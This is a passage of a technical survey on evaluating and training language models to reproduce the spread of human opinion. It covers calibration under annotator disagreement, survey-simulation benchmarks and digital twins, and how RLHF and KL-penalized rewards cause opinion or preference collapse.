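Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgments per item, collected by Nie and colleagues. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared it with an "oracle" that reports the human vote shares exactly. They also adjusted the model's temperature (*temperature scaling*), choosing the setting that gave the lowest ECE on the test data.

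| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removes most of RoBERTa's ECE but brings its probabilities only slightly closer to the votes. Baan and colleagues found that scaling reduced the number of items with very large errors, but also the number with nearly perfect reports. On average, the model was more certain than people before scaling and less certain afterward.

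They propose comparing the model with the human distribution on each item separately, using three measures. DistCE is the total variation distance. EntCE is the model's entropy minus the human entropy, so it is positive when the model's answer is too spread out and negative when it is too concentrated. RankCS is the share of items on which the model ranks all the options in the same order as people do. A wrong report can still get a perfect result on either of the last two. In the running example, (0.15, 0.30, 0.55) has an EntCE of zero although it reverses the order of the options, and (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) has the right order although it puts nearly all the probability on one option.

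DistCE has no such loophole when the human distribution is known. It is also stricter than calibration, because a model must tell questions apart to score well. In the example with two kinds of question, the 50/50 model has a DistCE of 0.4 on every question and the collapsed model has 0.1. Baan and colleagues describe DistCE as a proper scoring rule. That is true only when the model is scored against the full human distribution, but the distortion is small with 100 judgments per item.

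To show what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and scored the vote shares as if a model had reported them. Both versions of RoBERTa had far more large errors than these samples of human votes. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because the 20 votes are among the 100 used for scoring. Baan and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that few datasets have enough judgments per item to estimate the human distribution. They also note that a single distribution can hide subpopulations with different views.

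### Replies that keep calibration error

*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) later used DistCE and EntCE to compare language models with human opinion. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) take up the criticism but keep ECE and change the label. They draw a random annotator's answer for each item, repeat this 100 times and average the results. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.55 is then right 55% of the time if 55% of the population gives that answer, so the apparent underconfidence disappears.

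Their first experiment uses artificial data in which annotators agree on some items and split 70 to 30 on others. When they fitted the model's temperature to the majority labels, expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against labels from randomly chosen annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. This happened because the majority label is always the same on the contested items, so the best fit pushes its probability toward 100% instead of 70%.

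On ChaosNLI, a larger version of RoBERTa had an ECE of 27.8% against random annotators' labels. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced this to 10.6%, and fitting it to vote shares reduced it to 3.2%. Fitting it to a single random annotation per item worked about as well, at 2.8%, because the expected log loss is the same either way. The log loss improved much less, from 0.886 with majority labels to 0.862 with vote shares. Temperature scaling changes the spread of every report, but it can't add information about which items divide people.

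*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) replaces the labels in each bin with the average of the human probabilities. Leznik also proves that if the evaluator rounds the true probabilities to yes-or-no labels, a model that reports those probabilities can't reach an ECE of zero. In a simulation, such a model's ECE stayed at 0.115 whether there were 500 or 10,000 examples.

Leznik also argues, incorrectly, that ECE favors overconfident models even when the labels are random draws. The average absolute gap between the reported probability and each single answer does favor overconfidence, but ECE averages the answers in a bin before taking the gap. If the true share is 51% and there are enough questions, a report of 51% has a gap near zero and a report of 99% has a gap of 0.48.

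Both repairs still give a perfect score to the model that reports 50/50 on every question. Its answers all fall in one bin, where the average human probability and the share of random respondents who say "yes" are both 50%. Tao and colleagues therefore report the Brier score and log loss alongside ECE.

### A divided population or missing knowledge

A model may answer 50/50 because people are evenly divided or because it hasn't learned what people think. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If the network gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the drawing may be ambiguous, or the network may need more training to learn that everyone sees a duck. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*.

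A score based on one respondent per question can't distinguish between the two reasons for a spread-out answer. Its expected value depends only on the report and on the overall chance of each answer. Suppose a model reports 50/50 on a thousand questions and the evaluator has one answer to each, half of them "yes". The log loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether every question divides people evenly or people are unanimous on every question, with "yes" on half of them and "no" on the other half.

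Two respondents to the same question can separate these cases, as a short derivation shows. Let the model assign a probability to each pair of answers, and let the loss be minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed pair. A model that believes the population is evenly divided gives each of the four pairs a probability of 0.25. A model that believes people are unanimous, but doesn't know in which direction, gives "yes, yes" and "no, no" 0.5 each and the mixed pairs 0. Both give any single respondent a 50% chance of saying "yes". Their expected joint log losses are:

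| Model's belief | People are in fact unanimous | People are in fact evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Unanimous, direction unknown | 0.69 | infinite |

Both models lose 0.69 on the first respondent. Given that answer, the second model predicts with certainty that the next respondent will answer the same way, and it loses nothing more if people are unanimous. The first model still assigns 50% to each answer and loses another 0.69. Scoring the two respondents separately and adding the losses would give 1.39 for both models, so distinguishing them requires a joint prediction for the pair.

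The same calculation works for less extreme cases. In the test with 90/10 and 10/90 questions, a model that can't tell the two kinds apart should give each matching pair a probability of 0.41 and each mixed pair 0.09:

| Report | Log loss on one respondent | Joint log loss on two |
|---|---|---|
| The true spread on each question | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Either 90/10 or 10/90, kind unknown | 0.69 | 1.16 |
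| Evenly divided on every question | 0.69 | 1.39 |

Joint scoring therefore rewards a model for representing its own ignorance correctly, and more for knowing the answer. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. The model is trained on pairs of answers to the same input and sees one answer while predicting the other. An expert who knows the distribution gains nothing from seeing someone else's answer, so how much the model's prediction improves shows how much it doesn't know. The paper proves that if the predictions of pairs are calibrated, this improvement gives the correct variance of the true probabilities around the model's reported probabilities.

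Other methods look for the difference inside the model. One is to train several networks and compare them. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that their average can be even because every network predicts an even split or because each predicts a different answer with certainty. Johnson and colleagues warn that the networks can also agree with one another and be wrong, particularly when none of them can fit the pattern in the data. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, predict how many of five annotators will find an unstated argument in a tweet. Their model predicts the whole vote count instead of a single percentage, which separates the way a tweet leans from the model's confidence in that leaning. It matched the spread of votes better than a model trained on majority labels, without doing worse on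 a standard measure of classification quality.

### Reading a model's 50/50

A 50/50 report is weak evidence that a model represents disagreement in the population. It may be the best report for a model with no information about the question, since log loss and the Brier score both give 50/50 the best expected score when the two answers seem equally likely. If the population is unanimous, a reader who takes the report at face value will wrongly conclude that people are evenly divided.

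An evaluator can test this with an ordinary model and two respondents per question by taking the questions on which the model reports 50/50 and counting how often the two respondents agree. If people are evenly divided on each of these questions, two random respondents agree half the time. In the test with two kinds of question, they agree 82% of the time, and the difference of 0.32 is exactly the grouping term under the Brier score. This check measures how much the model missed, but not whether the model had any indication that it was missing something.

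To test whether a model's 50% reflects a divided population or the model's own uncertainty, the evaluator could tell it how one respondent answered and ask it to predict another's answer. A model that takes the population to be evenly divided should stay at 50%, and one that doesn't know the split should move toward the answer it was given. But a language model may move toward that answer only because it appears in the prompt. Although Liu and colleagues found that percentages a model states in words match the shape of human opinion better than token probabilities do, a stated "50%" can still be a guess.

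Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue that one distribution shouldn't have both meanings. They would use a model's probabilities for the variation in human answers and estimate the chance of error separately, for example with a second model trained to predict mistakes. The difference affects what a user should do next. If the spread comes from the model's lack of information about what people think, asking a few of them will help a great deal. If it comes from real disagreement, more answers will only confirm the split, and the user has to decide what to do about it.

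## What each score shows when applied to language models

Asking a language model for percentages instead of a single answer can bring its responses much closer to the spread of human opinion while barely changing its accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and sixteen from the World Values Survey. For each respondent's demographic profile, they used one prompt to request that person's answer to a question and another to request the probability of every option.

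Accuracy in this study is the share of respondents whose answer the model predicted. For the second prompt, the option with the highest stated probability counts as the prediction. To measure how well a model matched the population, the researchers also combined its answers for all profiles into one distribution per question and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the human one. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, so their values are about 1.4 times those from the formula given earlier.

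| Survey and model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, percentages | Divergence, single answer | Divergence, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| US, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.589 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| US, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.569 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| World, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.170 | 0.269 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| World, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
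| World, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.249 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

On the American survey, Haiku's divergence fell to about an eighth of its former value, while its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude the two prompts were equally good.

For example, suppose a population consists of two equal groups, which split 80 to 20 and 60 to 40 in favor of "yes", and a model has learned both splits exactly. When asked to predict each person's answer, it predicts "yes" for everyone and is right 70% of the time, but 100% of its predictions are "yes". When asked for percentages, it still ranks "yes" first for everyone, so its accuracy is still 70%, but its average estimate is now 70 to 30, which matches the population exactly. The divergence on the study's scale falls from 0.17 to 0.

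The models in the study behaved much like this one. When the researchers ran the same single-answer prompt twice on the American survey, only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's changed. People with the same profile disagree far more often. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, since the researchers asked the model to "predict how this specific person would answer". The best prediction for a person is the likeliest answer, so a tally of such predictions doesn't simulate a population, even if each one is sensible.

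Inaccurate answers can even bring a model's tally closer to the real one. With the single-answer prompt on the American survey, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models, had the lowest accuracy, at 0.496, but also the lowest divergence, at 0.056. Haiku had the highest accuracy and the highest divergence. A model that errs in various directions gives more varied answers, which can resemble real disagreement when only the totals are compared.

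### When both measures improve

On the World Values Survey, asking for percentages improved accuracy as well as divergence. Haiku's gain is doubtful, because 40% of its replies to the percentage prompt were unusable. Its accuracy of 0.269 covers only the usable ones, and counting the rest as wrong lowers it to 0.16, slightly below its score with the single-answer prompt. But Sonnet and Llama 70B, which had no unusable replies, improved on both measures.

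In the example with two groups, accuracy couldn't improve because the model's single answer was already the option it considered most likely. A gain in accuracy means that some single answers were not the model's most likely option. Most of the World Values Survey questions have ten-point scales, and uniform guessing over all sixteen questions would be right about 15% of the time. Haiku's single answers were right only slightly more often, at 17%. One possible cause is that synthetic answers bunch near the middle of a scale and miss people at the extremes, according to earlier findings cited in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for simulated survey respondents. If many people choose 1 or 10 and a model usually answers 6 or 7, it will do badly on both measures.

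Better information can therefore improve both accuracy and distributional fit when a model has the most common answer wrong. The two conflict when the model already predicts the most common answer and can only improve by describing the minority.

### The same models against simple baselines

Chen and colleagues' baseline, a lookup table, matched the best language model's accuracy on the American survey. The table relies on real people with a similar profile, or on a broader group if fewer than 20 match. A random forest, a statistical method trained on the same demographic details, was about as accurate, at 58.3%.

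Because the lookup table also produces percentages, the researchers could use log loss and the Brier score to score both it and the models against each person's answer. On the American survey, Sonnet had a log loss of 0.84 and the table 0.81, so they gave people's actual answers typical probabilities of 43% and 44%. Their Brier scores were 0.52 and 0.50.

On the World Values Survey, the size of the gap depends heavily on the score. The first row below is what uniform guessing would achieve if each of the sixteen questions counted equally:

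| Predictor | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.267 | 0.82 | 1.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.81 | 1.88 |
| Lookup table | 0.388 | 0.74 | 1.85 |

Sonnet's improvement over guessing is about half of the table's when measured by accuracy, a third by the Brier score, and four fifths by log loss. All three scores rank the predictors the same way, but a reader who saw only log loss would think the model was nearly as good as the table.

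The lookup table's weaknesses may explain part of this difference. It estimates its percentages from groups as small as 20 people, and in a group that small, there are often options on a ten-point scale that nobody chose. Log loss penalizes these gaps far more than the Brier score does, and a language model that gives every option some probability avoids the penalty.

### A close match in total, with the wrong people

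On the American survey, the models' combined percentages were nearly identical to the public's, yet the models predicted individuals no better than the lookup table. Both can be true because the combined percentages don't record who holds which view. Chidichimo and colleagues describe a study of a Dutch household panel with a similar result, in which the match to the distribution of answers was better but predictions of individuals were weak.

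Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a demographic trait explains. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models, a pattern the researchers call stereotyping.

Some of this effect could come from taking only the model's most likely answer. In the earlier example, half the population splits 80 to 20 between "yes" and "no" and the other half splits 30 to 70, so group membership explains about 25% of the variation in people's answers. A model that estimates both splits correctly but always gives the most likely answer will answer "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second. Group membership then explains 100% of the variation in its answers. Its overall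 split is 50 to 50, compared with the true 55 to 45, a divergence of only 0.002. The model therefore looks almost perfect in total but extremely stereotyped by group.

If models exaggerated group differences only because they gave single answers, the percentage prompt should reduce the exaggeration. On the World Values Survey, it lowered the typical excess in variation explained from 0.136 to 0.054 for Llama 70B, but only from 0.107 to 0.103 for Sonnet. On the American survey, Sonnet's excess rose from 0.081 to 0.104. The models therefore seem to exaggerate group differences for other reasons too.

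### Distances to one person's answer

The study includes a distance-based score meant to give credit for near misses. It takes the earth mover's distance between a predictor's percentages and one person's answer, in steps along the scale. As with other such distances to single answers, a report does best by concentrating at the median. The results show how large this advantage is in practice, because for a predictor that names only one option the distance is simply the average error, which the study also lists:

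| Survey and predictor | Error of a single answer | Distance from full percentages |
|---|---|---|
| US, lookup table | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| US, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| World, lookup table | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| World, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.84 | 2.22 |

By this distance, every predictor in the table scores better when it names one answer than when it describes the spread. The lookup table draws on the same people's answers in both columns, so its percentages contain all the information in its single answer and more. Sonnet's single answers on the American survey beat the lookup table's full percentages, 0.60 to 0.73. Accuracy, log loss and the Brier score also favor the lookup table over the models, so the comparison between models and baselines doesn't depend on this distance.

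### Digital twins and accuracy on a scale

A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a great deal of information about one person and answers questions on that person's behalf. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The person and the twin then answered the same new questions.

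The twins had an accuracy of 0.748, but this doesn't mean that they gave the right answer three quarters of the time. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. This makes high scores easy to get:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
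|---|---|---|
| None, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins score 0.119 higher than random answers, and a model given no information about the person scores 0.105 higher than random answers. But the correlation, which measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher, more than doubles when the model gets the full information.

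This kind of accuracy also discourages varied answers. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, a model that always answers at the midpoint scores 0.75, while one that draws its answers from the true spread scores 0.67. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model without personal information (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

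The researchers treat this lack of variation as a distortion and propose that future twins should match the human standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. For a twin that gives one answer per question, this goal conflicts with accurate prediction. When the twins' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with people's, the average squared error is smallest if the twins' answers vary only a fifth as much. That error is 0.96 times the variance of people's answers, and it would rise to 1.6 times if the twins' answers varied as much as people's at the same correlation. A forecaster who knows little about each person should therefore give similar answers for everyone, and only a perfect forecaster can match the human spread without adding error. This means we can't tell from low variation alone whether twins are poor forecasters or cautious ones.

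Lowering the model's temperature from 0.7 to 0, which removes nearly all random variation from its answers, raised accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752 and correlation from 0.197 to 0.232. An evaluator who chose settings by either score would therefore pick the one with the least random variation. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

### How the reading changes the distance

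The distance between a model and a population also depends on how the evaluator obtains the model's distribution. Meister and colleagues measured this on contested questions from OpinionQA, questions from international surveys, and a new set of ratings of how likely people were to read each of 235 books. They asked each model to describe a group, such as Democrats, and computed the average total variation distance from that group's real answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024:

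| Model | Stated percentages | A written sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |

An uninformed report that gives every option the same probability would score 0.363. GPT-4 does much better than this when asked for percentages and much worse when scored on its token probabilities. The ranking of the models also changes with the method. GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on stated percentages but loses to it on token probabilities, and Claude Opus drops from first of the four on stated percentages to third on written sequences.

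GPT-4 does poorly with token probabilities largely because it puts too much probability on one or two options. When the researchers flattened the probabilities by adjusting the temperature, GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, about the same as for its written sequences. The original probabilities must therefore have contained useful information about which answers were more popular. The same adjustment lowered Llama's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469, so concentration can't be the main reason for Llama's errors.

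Every model did worse when it wrote out 30 answers than when it stated percentages, by between 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Claude Opus. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it. Part of the difference is noise, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. The researchers suggest asking a model for percentages and then drawing the simulated answers with a random number generator.

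The human data are noisy too. In the book data, 346 people each rated 26 books, which gives about 38 ratings per book. If half of those ratings come from one group, even a perfect description of that group would have an average distance of about 0.15. Most of the distances for books are therefore less bad than they look. For comparison, the researchers asked crowd workers to estimate what percentage of other people gave each answer for the OpinionQA questions and the books, but not for the international surveys. The workers' estimates had a distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same questions.

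### The 99% answers of 2023

These results change how to interpret one of the first findings about opinion collapse. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option. For example, it gave more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden, although even Democrats were more divided.

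To find out whose opinion text-davinci-003 had collapsed to, "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" sharpened the percentages in each political group's answers until the most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, the model was closer to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates than to their real ones. The paper points out that comparing the model with only the most common answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats.

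Their main measure could also understate collapse. It divides the Wasserstein distance by the largest possible distance for the question and subtracts the result from 1. On the question about education spending, a model that put all its probability on "a top priority" would score 0.79 out of 1, and a uniform report would score 0.71. A model that never reports any disagreement could therefore have a high average score. The researchers noticed the problem by looking directly at the spread of the probabilities.

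They read everything from the probabilities of the first token, and Meister and colleagues later showed that this method can make a model seem far more one-sided than the percentages it states. The 99% figure therefore describes what text-davinci-003 would answer if asked the question many times, but doesn't establish that the model lacked information about dissenting Democrats. The distinction still matters for newer models, since Haiku and Sonnet state percentages close to those of the American public but give nearly the same reply every time when asked for one person's answer.

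### How often no answer has a clear majority

Opinion collapse matters because people often disagree. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often in GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines the World Values Survey with international polls by Pew. In 56.8% of its 28,763 question-country pairs, no option has more than 60% of the answers. The share is 46.3% with a cutoff of 55% and 66.0% with a cutoff of 65%.

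On these divided pairs, no model can agree with a random respondent more than 60% of the time unless it has information about the respondent. If the question has five or fewer options, putting all the probability on the most common answer scores no better under the Brier score than giving every option equal probability.

One of their examples asks people in Pakistan whether protecting the environment should have priority even if it slows economic growth and costs jobs:

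| Source | Completely agree | Mostly agree | Mostly disagree | Completely disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Model with a direct prompt | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Model with simulated viewpoints | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

For the last row, Wu and colleagues had a model write several viewpoints for each of several demographic groups, read off a distribution for each viewpoint, and averaged the distributions. Both model reports have "mostly agree" as their top answer, so they have the same accuracy, but their total variation distances from the respondents are 0.215 and 0.025.

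The averages over the whole dataset are less clear. The researchers say their method helps mainly by reducing collapse on divided questions. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, the method lowered the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) from 0.30 to 0.26 on divided questions, but also from 0.35 to 0.32 on questions with a clear majority. The direct prompt did worse where people agreed than where they disagreed. If its main fault were exaggerating the majority, one would expect the opposite.

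Another of their measures shows that, with the direct prompt, only 55% of the probability on divided questions went to the two answers most popular among people. A model that had collapsed onto the majority label would give those two answers 100%, so much of the error must come from putting probability on answers that few people choose. A distance combines this fault with over-concentration in one number, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is too concentrated also has to compare its spread with the human spread, as Baan and colleagues do with entropy.

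## What happens when a model is trained on each score

Developers also use scores to train models. A collapsed report, which puts all its probability on the most common answer, scores best on agreement with respondents. When a developer uses that score as a reward, rather than only to evaluate the model, training moves the model toward the collapsed report over many small updates.

### How a score changes a model's probabilities

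A language model computes a number, called a *logit*, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one option's logit raises its probability and lowers the others'. In *reinforcement learning*, the model samples an answer and receives a reward for it. Updates then raise the logits of answers with above-average rewards and lower the logits of the rest.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the sampled answer matches that of a randomly drawn respondent and 0 otherwise. Option k then has an expected reward of p_k, and the average reward is the respondent agreement, A = Σ p_k q_k. The average update changes the logit of option k in proportion to

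q_k · (p_k − A).

*Supervised fine-tuning* doesn't use the model's own answer. It takes the respondent's answer and makes it more probable, usually by reducing the cross-entropy, or average log loss. Its average update is proportional to

p_k − q_k.

These are the updates for two reports in the running example, where p = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15):

| Current report | Training signal | First option | Second option | Third option |
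|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true spread | agreement reward | +0.074 | −0.035 | −0.040 |
| The true spread | cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly all on the first option | agreement reward | +0.006 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| Nearly all on the first option | cross-entropy | −0.43 | +0.29 | +0.14 |

If a model already matches the true spread of opinion, training on cross-entropy keeps it there, while training on the agreement reward moves it away. The expected agreement reward is linear in the model's probabilities q, as it was for scoring, so the updates stop only when one option has all the probability. A model with nearly all its probability on one option recovers quickly under cross-entropy but becomes even more concentrated under the agreement reward.

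In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on answers it samples itself. If it gives the second option a probability of 1%, it samples that option about once in a hundred attempts, so the option seldom earns a reward even though 30% of people choose it. In supervised fine-tuning, the second option appears in 30% of the training examples, whatever probability the model gives it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward itself, and proposes a correction called inverse probability scaling. In its simplest form, such a correction divides each reward by the model's probability of the sampled answer. This cancels the factor q_k, so the average update is the same as for cross-entropy. But rare answers then bring very large rewards, which makes training noisy.

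### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers seldom maximize a reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose report is q0:

J(q) = Σ q_k r_k − β · KL(q‖q0).

Here r_k is the expected reward for option k, and β is the weight of the penalty. The optimum is

q*_k = q0_k · e^(r_k/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, solve the formula for r_k and put the result into J. The objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(q‖q*). Only the second term depends on q, and it is best when q = q*.

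Suppose the model starts with the true spread. The table compares a reward for matching a random respondent, with r = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), and a reward for matching the majority label, with r = (1, 0, 0):

| β | Reward for matching a respondent | Reward for matching the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0.26, 0.11) | (0.77, 0.15, 0.08) |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 0.04, 0.005) | over 99.99% on the first option |
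| 0.05 | (0.996, 0.004, 0.0001) | over 99.99% on the first option |

A model that starts with a perfect description of opinion therefore ends up with a worse one, and the penalty determines only how much worse. Since r and β appear only as the ratio r/β, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is hard to interpret unless the developer also states the scale of the rewards.

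*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option some probability if the starting model did, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The conclusion is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but at β = 0.1 the model gives a probability of 0.5% to an answer that 15% of people choose, which is opinion collapse in practice.

Rewarding the majority label is especially harmful on close questions. If people split 51 to 49 and β is 0.1, the reward for matching a respondent raises the model's probability of giving the more popular answer from 51% to 56%. The reward for matching the majority label raises it to more than 99.99%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that many prominent projects reduce annotators' preferences to a majority vote before training and so discard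 the size of the minority as noise.

### Preference collapse

Commercial language models usually learn from comparisons instead of survey answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a number that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model.

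Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this procedure distorts opinion even if the reward model is perfect. The standard assumption is that the chance of choosing a response from a set is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. A perfect reward for option k is then ln p_k, up to a constant, and the KL-penalized optimum is proportional to

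q0_k · p_k^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is the starting report multiplied by the true spread. A uniform starting model would reach p exactly. A model that already has the true spread would end up at (0.73, 0.22, 0.05), because training counts the same opinions twice. A nearly collapsed model would go from 0.98 to 0.99 on the first option, even though the reward model reflects that 45% of people disagree. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the trained model gives almost no probability to minority preferences.

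Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, so that the objective becomes

Σ q_k r_k − Σ q_k ln q_k.

By the same argument as before, the optimum is now proportional to e^(r_k) and doesn't depend on the starting model. If r_k = ln p_k, the optimum is p. The paper also proves that no other bonus based on a response's probability has this property for every set of rewards, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum.

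The correction works only if the rewards are on this logarithmic scale. With the plain agreement reward, r_k = p_k, the same bonus would produce (0.41, 0.32, 0.27), which is much more even than the true spread.

The entropy bonus also caused problems with free text, because most possible strings of words are nonsense and the bonus rewards a model for spreading probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the model no longer wrote natural sentences. Its *perplexity*, a measure that is low for predictable text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. They therefore gave the bonus only to responses that were reasonably probable under the starting model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

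With β = 1, this version reduced the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Because the target is the reward model, the improvement shows a closer match to people only as far as the reward model reflects their preferences. The improvement doesn't seem to come from more varied output, since in the Llama experiment the reported entropy of the model's text fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while its average response more than doubled in length.

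The assumption that choices are proportional to e^r can fail. Halpern and colleagues prove that a reward model with enough data and flexibility ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking may differ from the ranking by first choices. On the standard-of-living question, 44% chose "get worse", 35% "no change" and 20% "get better". If everyone at either end prefers "no change" to the opposite end, then "no change" beats "get worse" by 55 to 44 and "get better" by 79 to 20. "No change" therefore has the highest Borda score, and a model trained on comparisons with a weak penalty would collapse onto it, even though "get worse" is the most common answer.

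### A reward that keeps the spread

A developer can still train a model on its sampled answers without causing collapse. The expected Brier score is 1 − 2 Σ p_k q_k + Σ q_k², so minimizing it is the same as maximizing

2 Σ p_k q_k − Σ q_k².

The first sum is the respondent agreement, and the second is the chance that two of the model's own answers match. The model's reward should therefore be twice the first sum minus the second. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, use this reward to train a small model that chooses among listed options, and give a formula for estimating the reward from samples.

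In the simplest case, the model answers a question twice and one respondent answers it once. The reward is the number of the model's answers that match the respondent's, minus 1 if the model gave the same answer both times:

| Model's two answers | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both match the respondent | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Exactly one matches | 1 |
| Neither matches, and they differ | 0 |
| Neither matches, and they are the same | −1 |

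Repeating a correct answer adds nothing to the reward, and repeating a wrong one subtracts a point. The average reward is 1 minus the expected Brier score, so in the running example it is 0.415 for the true spread and 0.100 for a report that puts all its probability on the first option.

Cheng and colleagues draw 32 answers per question from the model and give each its own credit. Apart from a constant factor and a correction for noise, the credit is 1 if the answer matches the respondent's and 0 if it doesn't, minus the share of the other draws that gave the same answer. If the model's probabilities are known, a simpler version subtracts the probability of the sampled answer instead. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes such a reward and shows that its average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score. The expected credit for option k is p_k − q_k, the true share minus the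 model's probability, so it is zero for every option once the model reports the true spread.

This works only if the training program treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it computes the update. A developer who instead maximized the average credit, Σ q_k(p_k − q_k), would get (0.44, 0.32, 0.24), which is too even. The factor of two in the objective prevents this. It compensates for the self-agreement term changing twice as fast as it would if only one answer varied, since a change in q affects both answers in that term.

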